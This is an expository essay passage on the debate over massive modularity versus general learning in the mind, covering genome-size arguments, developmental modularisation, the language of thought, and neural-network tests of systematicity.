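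In *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules*, Woodward and Cowie reply that specialised mechanisms do not always outperform general ones. The outcome depends on how much the environment varies, how harmful each kind of mistake is, and how many resources it takes to build a mechanism that avoids it. They cite evidence that early humans lived through unstable climates and changing social conditions, where flexibility would have been valuable. Carruthers can answer that specialised mechanisms are flexible too, since the ant's mechanism works wherever the food is, but that flexibility does not extend to new kinds of problem. Cosmides and Tooby compare a general mechanism with each specialised one on the task the specialised one is built for, so they leave out the situations in which a general mechanism would be most useful.

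A mind could also have both general and specialised mechanisms. In *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science*, Egeland (2022) suggests that a general mechanism could work quickly by coordinating specialised ones, as the immune system plausibly does.

Cosmides and Tooby also argue that a creature can learn from its mistakes only if it can recognise them, and that no single standard of error works for every decision. For example, a brother is a good person to share food with but a bad choice of mate. The only measure common to all these decisions is their effect on how many copies of a person's genes reach later generations, and nobody can observe that in time to learn from it.

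Some useful knowledge is therefore out of reach of any individual learner. Carruthers takes an example from a 1973 paper by Robert Trivers and Dan Willard. In some species, a few males father many offspring while others father none. A mother in poor condition then has more grandchildren, on average, if she invests in daughters, and a mother in good condition has more if she invests in sons. She could not learn this from her own life, because she would have to compare how many grandchildren many different mothers have. Carruthers cites a 1991 study of American women in which low-status mothers breast-fed daughters for longer than sons and tended to wait longer to have a second child if the first was a girl. High-status mothers showed the opposite pattern. He concludes that women have an evolved mechanism that adjusts how much they want another child, or how much they invest in the one they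 have, without their knowing why.

The same example shows how selection can solve the problem without a mental module. Carruthers says that deer mothers in poor condition give birth to more females, apparently through a bodily process that involves no desires. The American findings do not rule out a similar process in people.

Woodward and Cowie have a more general answer to both arguments. Learners need some built-in help, but it need not be specialised knowledge or reasoning. Newborn babies tend to look at anything roughly like a face, and they seem to enjoy looking at faces. Those two biases could be enough for ordinary learning to build a face-recognition system in the cortex. Similarly, separate built-in rewards for food, safety and company would give a single learner several standards of error. Carruthers would probably count the systems that produce those rewards as modules. If he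 is right, we have good reason to think that human *motives* come from many specialised mechanisms, but this does not tell us how many mechanisms people use to form beliefs.

### Arguments from design and from animals

Carruthers's argument from design does not depend on any particular problem that our ancestors faced. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Evolution constructs biological systems a little at a time.
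2. Complex systems that arise in this way need to consist of parts that can change separately.
3. The human mind is a complex biological system.
4. So the human mind probably consists of such parts.

The second step comes from the economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon, who in 1962 imagined two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. One has to start again whenever the telephone interrupts him. The other makes stable units of ten parts and then joins them, so he loses little work when he is interrupted. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added, the second watchmaker will finish a ten-part unit about 90% of the time (0.99 to the power of 10), while the first will finish a watch only about once in 23,000 attempts. Evolution faces a similar difficulty if improving one part of an animal disrupts all the others.

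Villena objects that Simon's reasoning supports stable parts of some kind, which need not be cognitive modules. Woodward and Cowie deny that the parts of an organism can always change separately. The genes and developmental processes that give humans two lungs also make the whole body roughly symmetrical, so selection could not easily add a third lung without changing anything else. The brain may be similar. In 1995 Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington reported that the sizes of different brain structures vary together predictably across mammal species. Selection may therefore be unable to enlarge one region for one task. But it could still change the wiring within a region, so this finding limits the argument from design without refuting it.

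Woodward and Cowie also reject the assumption that each function has its own mechanism. Evolution usually adapts what is already there, as with feathers, which first kept animals warm and only later helped them fly. Judging how many things are in view requires picking out objects, which requires detecting edges and depth, and each of these abilities also serves many other tasks. It is therefore unclear whether to count one module or a dozen. Carruthers agrees that evolution improvises. He expects many modules to be clumsy assemblies of older parts, some of which they share, and he points out that damage to the connections could still disable one module and spare another. His reply accounts for shared parts but weakens the second step of his argument. If two modules share a part, a change that improves one may harm the other, which is the problem modular design was supposed to solve.

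The argument from animals starts from evidence that other species have specialised minds. Some of this evidence comes from conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal predicts food. A longer delay between signal and food does not slow the learning if experimenters lengthen the gaps between trials in the same proportion. The delay should slow it if each pairing strengthens a link, as psychologists have often assumed in treating conditioning as the standard case of general learning. The psychologist Randy Gallistel concluded that the animals are instead estimating rates of return, as a forager needs to, with a mechanism specialised for timing. Carruthers argues that human minds developed from minds like these by small additions and so are probably modular too.

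Wilson replies that most of the evidence shows only that animals have several distinct systems, such as different kinds of memory, and not that these systems are modules in any demanding sense. He also argues that although no single small change could turn a massively modular mind into a different sort of mind, a long series of small changes could, just as a species can gradually lose any other trait. At least five million years of evolution separate us from the ancestors we share with other living animals. The argument from animals gives us some reason to expect that people inherited specialised mechanisms, but only research on people can show what has happened to those mechanisms since.

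### One reader with a library

In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, Samuels called evolutionary psychologists' support for massive modularity "both unwarranted and unmotivated". He has described an alternative, the library model, in which a person has a great deal of innate specialised knowledge but only general-purpose processors for using it. There might be one "book" about physical objects, another about living things and a third about other people's minds, and the same processors would read them all. The books would be modules in something like Chomsky's sense. This model could explain how our ancestors coped with many different problems, so their success does not show that they had many processors.

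Carruthers, in *Moderately Massive Modularity*, prefers separate processors, mainly because he thinks each one can finish in time only if it has limited access to background knowledge. The usual evidence for modules does not show which of the two models is right. Young children understand a surprising amount about objects and people, but this could come from an innate body of information or an innate processor. Some stroke patients have trouble only with concepts of living things, and they may have lost either the information or the processor. Finding that people reason about two subjects in the same way would not settle the question either, because Carruthers allows that the brain may contain many copies of one procedure, perhaps using the same kind of statistical inference to learn words and to work out the shapes of objects.

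A better test would look for patients who still know the facts about a subject but can no longer reason from them. Suppose a woman can say that whales breathe air and that animals that breathe air drown if they cannot surface, but cannot work out what happens to a whale under unbroken ice. If she reasons normally about machines, and another patient has the reverse problem, this would count against the library model, because both patients have the relevant knowledge and a working general reasoning mechanism. The evidence would still not be conclusive. Woodward and Cowie warn that damaged brains reorganise themselves, and that some systems without modules can show the same contrasting deficits.

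Experimenters could also ask healthy people to solve two problems at once. If the same processor handles animals and machines, a puzzle about animals should interfere with a puzzle about machines as much as a second puzzle about machines would. If separate processors handle them, it should interfere less. Some interference would be consistent with either model, because both puzzles may also depend on attention and short-term memory.

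### Getting information to the right specialist

Fodor argued in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) that if the mind has many modules, something must ensure that each one gets the right information. Suppose one module deals with social bargains and another with physical dangers. If a single sorter separates bargains from dangers, it has to consider both kinds of situation, so it is less specialised than either module. If each module has its own sorter, we have to explain how each sorter gets the right information. With hundreds of modules, a single sorter begins to look like the general intelligence that the theory was meant to replace.

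The anthropologist Clark Barrett answered in 2005 by comparing mental specialists to enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells. An enzyme drifts among thousands of kinds of molecule and acts only on those that fit its shape, so nothing has to deliver them to it. Mental specialists could work similarly if perception and memory put their results into a shared pool and each specialist responded only to items in the right format. Barrett and Kurzban therefore distinguish the information a mechanism can reach from the information it can process. A mechanism for judging how common things are might search the whole of memory but be able to use only frequencies, such as "three times out of ten". Unlike Fodor's modules, which can reach only a narrow range of information, Barrett's specialists can have access to a wide range even though they process only a small part of it.

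This removes the need for a central sorter, but only if an item's format is a good guide to its subject. The idea works well for speech, which has a distinctive sound, but bargains have no particular look or sound. The sentence "I'll see you tomorrow" can be a promise, a threat or a goodbye, so something has to interpret it before a specialist in bargains can respond. Barrett's defenders can say that this happens in stages, in which simple specialists add labels that later ones respond to. If so, people should make characteristic mistakes when something has the right cues but belongs to the wrong category, much as they see faces in the fronts of cars. The model also needs a way to settle conflicts when several specialists respond to the same item and prompt different actions.

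### Putting the results together

If each module handles its own subject, it is hard to explain how people combine subjects in a single thought. People can think about horses, then about beliefs, and then wonder why they were thinking about both. Carruthers remarks that he can suppose that a red dragon is on the roof, dreaming of diamonds, which perhaps no one has supposed before.

Carruthers and the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke think that language combines information from different modules. We can talk about anything we can think about, so the language system must receive information from every other module, and grammar lets it put that information into one sentence. In *The cognitive functions of language*, Carruthers (2002) contrasts this with the more common view among cognitive scientists that language only communicates thoughts that people form without it.

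The main evidence comes from experiments on finding one's way. In 1986 Ken Cheng showed rats where food was in a rectangular box, disoriented them and put them back. They searched equally often in the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite, which has the same shape, for example a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right. They could have distinguished the two corners by a strong smell or pattern on one wall, but they didn't, although rats can use such clues in other situations. Linda Hermer and Spelke found that young children made the same mistake in a room with one brightly coloured wall. Adults usually avoid it. But in 1999 Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson kept adults' language systems busy by having them repeat speech as they listened to it, and these adults also relied on the shape of the room alone, while adults who copied a complex rhythm did not. People seem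 to need something like the phrase "left of the blue wall" to combine the shape of the room with its colour.

Later work has weakened this interpretation. In 2002 Amy Learmonth, Lynn Nadel and Nora Newcombe reported that young children who ignored a coloured wall in a small room used it in a larger one. The children's language ability was presumably the same in both rooms, so language cannot be the only way to combine the two kinds of information.

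Woodward and Cowie raise a more basic difficulty. Besides combining ideas, a mind has to assess which modules' results matter at the moment, decide what outcome would be best, and work out how to bring it about. A "module" that did all this would be Fodor's central system under another name. Carruthers replies that language does not do all of it. Once language has produced a sentence that combines several subjects, existing modules can draw conclusions from it, and children may develop the ability to suppose new things through pretend play. He admits that these are hard problems, and in *Moderately Massive Modularity* he accepts a non-modular arena for thought, although he thinks that modules supply everything in it. His proposal plausibly explains how a person could entertain the thought about the dragon, but it explains much less well how she knows which of the countless possible combinations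 is worth considering.

### Whether the two sides really disagree

Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, argue that the whole debate rests on a confusion. They distinguish three levels of describing a mind. The intentional level describes a person who has beliefs, makes decisions and directs her attention. The functional level, which combines Marr's top two levels, describes only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs. The implementational level is Marr's hardware level. Vanilla ice cream can likewise be described by its taste, its chemistry or its physics, and it would be a mistake to fault a drawing of the vanillin molecule for leaving out the taste.

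Pietraszewski and Wertz place Fodor at the intentional level, because they think his modules are just the parts of the mind that a central "you" cannot reach. Evolutionary psychologists work at the functional level, where there is no central "you". A critic who objects that people can stop and think about an unfamiliar problem is therefore no longer addressing the functional claim, because that thinking must also consist of mechanisms. On this reading, massive modularity is hardly controversial, since everything the mind does depends on mechanisms with functions.

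Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, replies that many people on both sides use "module" to mean a domain-specific mechanism, which makes sense at the functional level. They disagree about whether the mind also contains mechanisms that work on a wide range of subjects, and only evidence can settle that. The theory of natural selection implies that complex mechanisms evolved because they were useful, but does not imply that each has a narrow subject matter. Egeland is right, and Fodor's claim that perception is encapsulated also makes sense at the functional level, because an engineer can establish whether one program has access to another's database without supposing that either contains a self.

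Egeland recommends that researchers state which of Fodor's marks they mean and then derive predictions that could turn out to be false. He gives intelligence tests as an example. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, as we would expect if a general ability contributes to all of them. Many evolutionary psychologists instead describe several independent intelligences, but if these were fully independent, the scores should not be correlated. However, the scores could also be correlated without a general mechanism, because good health or well-insulated nerve fibres might improve all the specialised mechanisms together.

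## The view that the mind is mainly a general learner

Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism" and many blank sheets. He hoped that engineers could program a simple, childlike mind and then educate it, instead of programming an adult mind. Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, connects the remark with the empiricist philosophers John Locke and David Hume, who held that our ideas come from experience.

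On this view, most of an adult's specialised skills, and even the brain areas that specialise in them, develop through learning, as happens with reading.

### A prior, a reward system and a learning algorithm

The universal learning hypothesis, proposed in 2015, is an unusually explicit version of this view. According to this hypothesis, a newborn mind has a prior, a reward system and a learning algorithm. The prior is a bias towards some ways of modelling the world, and in a brain it corresponds to the rough initial layout. The reward system scores what happens, and the learning algorithm keeps adjusting the mind's internal program to earn more reward. Evolution also supplies a small library of simple circuits, including some crude control of the senses and muscles. Almost everything else, including walking, arithmetic and courtship, comes from learning.

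Taste shows how the parts might work together. Babies have basic taste detectors and a simple built-in scale of good and bad. Feedback from digestion and general health then revises the scale, so many adults come to enjoy bitter drinks such as coffee and beer.

Under the universal learning hypothesis, what a region of the cortex does should depend largely on the signals it receives. Supporters cite experiments on rewired ferrets as evidence. Under evolved modularity, particular regions would instead contain complex innate circuitry for particular tasks, and learning would mostly supply data and adjust settings.

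The two views also explain cognitive biases differently. Suppose a man tests positive for a rare disease and ignores its rarity when estimating his chance of having it. An evolutionary psychologist might attribute the error to an innate shortcut that served our ancestors well enough. On the universal learning hypothesis, he probably never had the time, teaching or motivation to learn a better method. Some biases could still come from innate limits, but education should matter most.

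This makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Its supporters say that an inability to learn something isn't evidence against a general learner, just as an old computer chip is still general-purpose even if it can't finish some calculations within our lifetimes. They can also blame a bias on poor teaching. Both replies are reasonable, but they leave few observations that could count against the view. One would be a bias that appeared in people of every upbringing and survived long, well-designed training.

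Even a general learner needs a prior, because it has to favour some patterns over others. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, cites a theorem that no learning algorithm does well on every possible distribution of data. A rich enough prior could contain all the specialists that Cosmides and Tooby propose, so supporters of general learning need some reason to think that the human prior is small.

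### Counting the genome's bits

Their main reason is the size of the genome. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four possible bases, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. *Lost in translation* compares this to roughly the contents of an old compact disc.

The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Storing one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador's fuller estimate counts the bits needed to specify where each connection goes. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. For 10¹⁴ connections, that comes to 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, which also has to specify the rest of the body.

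Supporters of the universal learning hypothesis conclude that nearly all the complexity of an adult mind must be learned. Zador starts from much the same figures but concludes that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig different burrows, and a mouse reared by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

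The numbers are compatible with both conclusions because they measure the length of a list that names every connection separately, and a genome need not contain such a list. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size, although a brain wired that way would be of little use. *Constructive connectomics* proposes a more realistic scheme for the mouse, whose wiring would take about 10 terabytes to list connection by connection. In this scheme, as cells divide, related cells express their genes in similar ways, which produces chemical gradients across the growing brain. The gradients form a network that neurons' outgoing fibres can follow over long distances.

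So the human genome is too small to specify every synapse in the brain. By contrast, the worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and a table of every possible connection between them would take about 91,000 bits, a tiny part of its genome. Humans could still have innate specialists, because the wiring of such specialists might follow compact rules. It also doesn't follow that learning supplies the information the genome lacks. Chance events during growth could make two brains differ in billions of synapses, and those differences need not amount to knowledge of anything.

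Some critics of massive modularity argue that humans have too few genes to build so many modules. In 2005 the philosopher David Buller estimated that about 15,000 human genes help to build the brain and that 5,000 of these help to build the sense organs. He thought the remaining 10,000 were too few for hundreds or thousands of complicated modules. Plaisance, Reydon and Elgin (2012), in *Why the (gene) counting argument fails in the massive modularity debate*, reply that a module does not need genes of its own, because genes act in combination and one gene can affect many traits. They cite the psychologist Gary Marcus, who pointed out that thousands of genes help to build an arm and thousands help to build a leg, but probably only a handful are specific to the arm. Woodward and Cowie also thought that gene counts could not settle the matter, but they took the counts as a reminder that evolutionary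 psychologists have yet to explain how genes could specify a cognitive module.

### Compressing a skill into a short code

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, showed with artificial neural networks that a short code can specify a particular skill. They started with a network that recognises handwritten digits and has about 600,000 weights, the adjustable strengths of the connections between its units. They gave each unit a binary label and trained a second, much smaller network to act as a genome. The small network receives the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces all the weights of the large network.

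The researchers trained the large network on digits for a few steps, trained the small one to approximate the resulting weights, used that approximation as the large network's new starting point, and repeated the cycle. A small network with about 2,000 parameters eventually produced a large one that read 94% of new digits correctly before any training of its own. Guessing would have scored 10%, and ordinary training reached about 98%. An even smaller "genome", which compressed the weights 1,038-fold, gave 79%. When the researchers shuffled the weights, performance fell to chance, so the ability depended on the pattern of connections and not just on the sizes of the weights.

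The digit-reading weights were specialised for their task, and starting from them slightly slowed a network learning to recognise clothing. In a later experiment, Shuvaev and colleagues compressed a nine-layer network that sorted colour photographs into categories such as cats and aeroplanes. Starting from its first two layers helped a network learn to read house numbers, but starting from its last two slowed learning. An innate code can apparently hold both general-purpose features and machinery for one task.

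These experiments show that innate specialisation is possible with little information, but not that human genes encode it this way. Compressing a network a thousandfold is far easier than compressing the brain's wiring 600,000-fold to fit in the genome, though an innate specialist would occupy only a small part of the brain. The tasks were also much simpler than choosing a mate or detecting a cheat. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applies the method to a network already made of modules, using a small network to generate the connections between them. The resulting networks needed fewer parameters and withstood disturbance better than networks trained directly, so a tight limit on innate information may be an advantage.

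### Modules that form during childhood

A mind could begin without specialised modules and develop them later, a process the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith called modularisation. In *Précis of Beyond modularity* (1994) she rejected Fodor's assumption that modules are there from the start. She also disagreed with the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who described children as passing through stages that change their thinking on every subject at once. She thought infants have a few innate predispositions that give development a "small but significant kickstart" by directing attention to the right things.

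Karmiloff-Smith (1998) described the innate starting points as domain-relevant. For example, a patch of cortex might be good at handling rapid sequences, which would make it well suited to speech but not dedicated to it, since it might process other rapid sounds too. As the child listens to people talking, this patch handles speech better than other patches do, receives more of it, and gradually stops responding to much else. By adulthood it could have most of Fodor's marks of a module, including its own circuitry and a characteristic pattern of breakdown.

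This matters for how we interpret brain damage. In *An Alternative to Domain-general or Domain-specific Frameworks for Theorizing about Human Evolution*, Karmiloff-Smith argues that when an adult loses one category of knowledge after an injury, we cannot infer whether babies have a module for it, because the specialisation may have taken years to form. She makes a similar point about Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which people often speak much better than their spatial abilities would suggest. A small difference early in life could affect everything a child learns afterwards, so an adult's uneven abilities might result from that difference rather than from a spared language module and a damaged spatial one.

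Buller and Hardcastle likewise accept that adult brains are at least partly modular, but deny that they contain many genetically specified, encapsulated modules. Bonatti (1997), in *How far beyond modularity?*, questioned whether Karmiloff-Smith's criticisms apply to the view she was criticizing. Her criticisms count against Fodor's claim that modules are innately specified, but they are much weaker against his claim that adult perception is encapsulated, since a system could become encapsulated through practice.

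### General-purpose faculties

Buckner proposes what he calls a domain-general modular architecture. In this view, the mind has separate innate faculties, such as memory, attention and imagination, none of which is tied to a particular subject matter. They are modules only in the loose sense of distinct parts with distinct jobs, and Fodor would have called them horizontal faculties.

Critics often assume that empiricists cannot consistently appeal to innate faculties. Marcus described cognition as a function of algorithms, formats for representing information, innate knowledge and experience. He said that empiricists set the formats and innate knowledge to zero and the algorithms to almost nothing. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn accused Hume of "cheating" when he appealed to the imagination. Buckner answers that Hume's rule was about where simple ideas come from, and that Hume never meant the machinery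 for combining ideas to come from experience. As Quine noticed, even the strictest behaviourists relied on a great many innate mechanisms.

This version of general learning answers some of the objections to a blank slate. A learner with working memory can hold on to a rule while testing it, and one with imagination can try out an action without the risk of performing it. Neither faculty requires innate knowledge of predators or cousins. But the proposal must explain how such faculties pick out the few memories or possibilities worth considering, the same difficulty Carruthers faced with language.

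### A learning system and a steering system

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes that more than 90% of the brain's volume becomes useful to the animal only through learning. This part includes the cortex, the striatum (a group of structures beneath the cortex) and the cerebellum at the back of the head. The rest, chiefly the brainstem and hypothalamus, works from birth.

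Evolution can fix the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and how fast each region learns, even in a system that learns from scratch. Byrnes says that 50,000 regions with 50,000 different learning algorithms would satisfy his definition of learning from scratch, and Carruthers could accept that description of his learning modules. Byrnes is a believer in general learning because he also claims that the whole cortex runs roughly one algorithm, with different settings and inputs in different places.

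He calls the innate part the steering subsystem, because it sends rewards and other teaching signals to the learning part. In *Two subsystems* (2026), he suggests that a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn, while a person's rewards high social status, so similar learning systems could acquire very different skills. The steering subsystem can also act alone. For example, one circuit in a mouse's brainstem detects an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird, and another makes the mouse run away. A mouse that had to learn this response by trial and error might be killed before it learned.

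The example also explains why the brain might process vision twice. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, the genome cannot determine in advance which of its neurons will represent an approaching bird, so evolution cannot wire those neurons to an escape reflex. The reflex requires a second, cruder visual system whose layout is the same in every mouse. By Barrett and Kurzban's definition, that bird detector is an evolved specialist. Byrnes's theory is thus close to massive modularity about drives and reflexes, and to the universal learning hypothesis about most other skills. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes a related idea, that evolution built many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex.

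Some innate behaviour may even depend on learning. Byrnes imagines a bird that is born able to judge a good song but unable to sing one. It tries out sounds until it produces a song that its brainstem registers as good, so every bird of the species ends up singing much the same song. Zador's mice might learn to burrow in the same way, and the behaviour would then be inherited even though each mouse had to learn it. Byrnes complains that Zador never considers in his paper whether the cortex and the brainstem might differ so sharply.

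His best anatomical evidence concerns granule cells, tiny cells that make up more than half of the brain's neurons. They seem to mix nearby incoming signals at random. If they do, the cells that receive the mixtures can use them only by learning what each one indicates. But it is uncertain whether the mixing is random in vertebrates. The direct evidence he cites comes from fruit flies, where genetically identical animals have different connections in a comparable structure.

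Newborns offer a clearer test, since any useful behaviour they have not learned should come from outside the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. But the test is difficult to run. Psychologists have long reported that newborns copy an adult who sticks out his tongue, but babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so they may not be copying. Older babies may have already learned the behaviour being tested, since by three months a baby has been awake for about four million seconds. Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from how well the theory explains the facts about the brain and behaviour he applies it to. This is some evidence for the theory, but a flexible theory can often explain facts its author already knows.

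### Core knowledge and the nativist reply

Elizabeth Spelke thinks infants start with more than this. In her view, they have six innate systems of core knowledge, which give them early concepts such as object, agent, number and space. A baby who has the concept of an object expects a toy to continue to exist behind a screen, and does not have to work this out from patterns of colour. These systems are specialised but apply broadly, since almost everything a baby sees contains objects. Buckner remarks that some people would call a view at this point on the spectrum "slightly nativist" and others would call it "mostly empiricist".

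Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, core knowledge, and the rationalism–empiricism debate*, think that Spelke's evidence strongly supports innate concepts but that her six systems are "too confining". They appeal to the poverty of the stimulus, the argument that what children come to know goes beyond what their experience could have taught a general learner. Laurence and Margolis (2024), in *The Building Blocks of Thought*, give seven arguments that many concepts, in many domains, are either innate or the products of specialised learning mechanisms. They accept that people learn new concepts, and reject Fodor's extreme view that nobody can. Their earlier list of likely domains included predators, disease, kinship, tools and social norms.

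The poverty of the stimulus argument depends on our estimate of what a general learner could extract from a child's experience. Large language models have made that estimate less certain by learning grammar from text, although they need far more of it than any child hears. Controlled-rearing experiments on animals avoid part of this problem. As Zador notes, monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, so the preference cannot come from experience with faces. Byrnes can still attribute it to the brainstem and the rest to learning. To answer him, nativists need evidence of innate concepts that guide reasoning, not just innate preferences about where to look.

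Disease would make a better test than objects, because it is a narrower subject and children have less experience of it. Researchers could teach young children about an unfamiliar illness and an invented machine fault that spreads by the same rules, using the same number of examples and equally interesting stories. A general learner with no relevant experience should find the two about equally hard. If children reliably learned the rules of contagion sooner, and their experience of colds and hand-washing could not explain it, Laurence and Margolis would have evidence for a specialised learning mechanism.

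## Whether thought works like a program at all

The dispute so far has been about which computations a mind runs and how it divides them among its parts. Some critics object to the starting point and say that thinking is nothing like running a program. They may be denying any of three claims:

1. A suitably programmed computer could simulate a person's thinking.
2. Thinking is computation, so anything that performed the right computation would be thinking.
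3. The computation consists of applying explicit rules to symbols.

A computer can simulate a process that is not itself a computation. A weather program can follow a storm hour by hour, but the storm isn't computing anything, and simulating it doesn't produce rain. Computation also need not involve explicit rules. A neural network gets its answers by multiplying and adding huge quantities of numbers, most of which don't stand for anything a person could name.

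The stronger claims do imply the weaker ones. If thinking is rule-following with symbols, it is computation, and if it is computation of the kind Turing defined, a computer can simulate it. A successful objection to simulation would therefore refute all three claims, whereas an objection to explicit rules could succeed without refuting the other two. In the four best-known objections, Lucas and Penrose argue against simulation, Searle and van Gelder each argue against computation, and Dreyfus argues mainly against rules.

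### The language of thought

In 1975 Fodor proposed that people think in a language of thought, an inner system of symbols that combine into sentence-like structures. The best-known argument for it comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Any English speaker who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and anyone who can think one of those thoughts can think the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. A tourist with a phrase book lacks it, because she can memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

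Grammar explains why speakers differ from a tourist who has memorized a phrasebook. If a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, then "John", "the girl" and "loves" yield four sentences, and a speaker who knows the rule can form all four. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts must also have reusable parts. They expected the same of animals' thoughts, and were prepared to bet that any animal that could learn to pick a picture of a square larger than a triangle could also learn to pick one of a triangle larger than a square.

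Their target was connectionism. They accepted that somebody could wire a network to have both thoughts about John and the girl, but wiring it to have only one would be just as easy. A network might have one unit for John as lover and another for John as beloved, no more connected to each other than to a unit for "has a handle". *Systematicity redux* sets out the dilemma that connectionists then face. They have no adequate theory of thought if their networks do not explain systematicity, and no alternative to a language of thought if their networks explain it by implementing one.

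The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa objected that symbols do not guarantee systematicity either, as *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. A Turing machine with symbols for John, Mary and loving could have a program that writes "John loves Mary" but never "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, answer that a symbol system has such a gap only if somebody adds a special restriction, while a network needs something extra to avoid the gap. This is a reasonable reply, but it turns the argument into one about simplicity, in which symbols lead us to expect systematic minds but don't guarantee them.

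Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The best game in town*, revived the language of thought with evidence from experiments. They list six properties of such a language:

- It has separate parts for separate things.
- A part stays the same whatever role it plays, so "Mary" is one symbol whether she loves or is loved.
- Its sentences apply a predicate to a subject.
- It has logical words such as "not" and "or".
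- Its sentences can feed into many kinds of inference.
- It can express abstract categories, whose members need not look alike.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that these properties occur together in object perception, in the reasoning of infants and animals, and in the snap judgements of adults. They accept that minds may also use images, associations and something like neural networks.

In one of the animal experiments, published in 2021, Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues hid food under one cup in each of two pairs. When monkeys saw that one cup was empty, they tended to choose the other cup in that pair, as they would if they had reasoned "it's under this one or that one, it's not under this one, so it's under that one". They might instead have adjusted their estimate of the odds that each cup held food, without any mental equivalent of "or" or "not". The result suggests that the monkeys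 reasoned in an orderly way, but it is weaker evidence about the format of their thoughts.

In *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, Chalmers replies that this evidence supports only half of Fodor's theory. He accepts that thoughts have structure, so that the concept *Biden* can combine with *president* and then with *from Delaware*. He rejects the claim that the mind computes by operating on those concepts as basic units. In a conventional program, the symbol for Biden is the smallest unit the program operates on, whereas in most neural networks a concept is a pattern across many units, and the computing happens among those units. Chater and Oaksford had likewise argued in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990) that networks can have structured representations, so structure does not distinguish them from conventional programs.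 A mind could therefore have a language of thought without following explicit rules over symbols.

### Teaching a network to be systematic

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tried to meet the challenge with a trained network. They first taught 25 people an invented language from 14 examples. "Dax" meant a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" tripled the word before it, so "dax fep" meant three red circles. "Kiki" swapped whatever was on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" meant a blue circle, then a red one. People interpreted new combinations correctly 80.7% of the time. About a quarter of their errors came from treating every word as the name of one circle.

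The network was a small transformer, the design behind today's large language models. It was trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own small language, and was then given the same test as people, with its connection weights frozen. In the most successful run, the answers it rated most probable were all correct. When Lake and Baroni sampled from its range of answers, it scored 82.4% and made some of the same mistakes as people. The researchers had put such mistakes into the training data at roughly the human rate, which makes the resemblance less impressive.

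Goodale and Mascarenhas tried 100 other strings in the same language. The network was right on 51 of them however they assigned colours to words, and always wrong on 25. On one string, its accuracy was 62% when the least familiar word meant green and 16% when it meant yellow. The network had been trained on words that produced between two and eight circles, and it could not learn a word that repeated a circle nine times or one that left the circle unchanged.

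Lake and Baroni had warned that their method would not extend to kinds of problem the network had never practised. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, found a failure that this warning does not cover. They trained the same kind of network and showed it two functions of familiar types, one that reversed its arguments and one that kept them in order. They then asked for chains that used the first function, then the second, then the first again. The network got none right. When asked for the inner part and the outer step separately, it answered both correctly in 98.8% of cases. Most of its wrong answers were what it would have given if the first function had appeared three times.

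This is very close to the gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn said networks would permit. But nobody has tested people on the same chains, so it isn't known how much better people would do. And a network with 1.4 million parameters, trained on one kind of puzzle, is a poor guide to what larger networks can learn.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a network about 50,000 times larger, Llama3-70B. They gave it two sequences with the same pattern, such as "mat dog mat" and "sun pen sun", and then an incomplete one, such as "cup lid", where the right last word is "cup". It supplied the right word 95% of the time. They traced this ability to three groups of attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. Heads in the early layers label each word by its role in the pattern,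 A or B. Those in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and later heads find the word that has that role. As the researchers disabled the most important heads in any one group, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. Disabling other heads had no such effect until almost all of them were disabled.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports role-labelling heads in transformers trained from scratch on such a task, too. Apparently a general learner can acquire something like the variables of algebra without anyone building them in. That supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that symbols are needed, but also their opponents' view that symbols can be learned. However, the role labels in Llama3-70B carried traces of the particular words, so the model was only approximately a symbol system.

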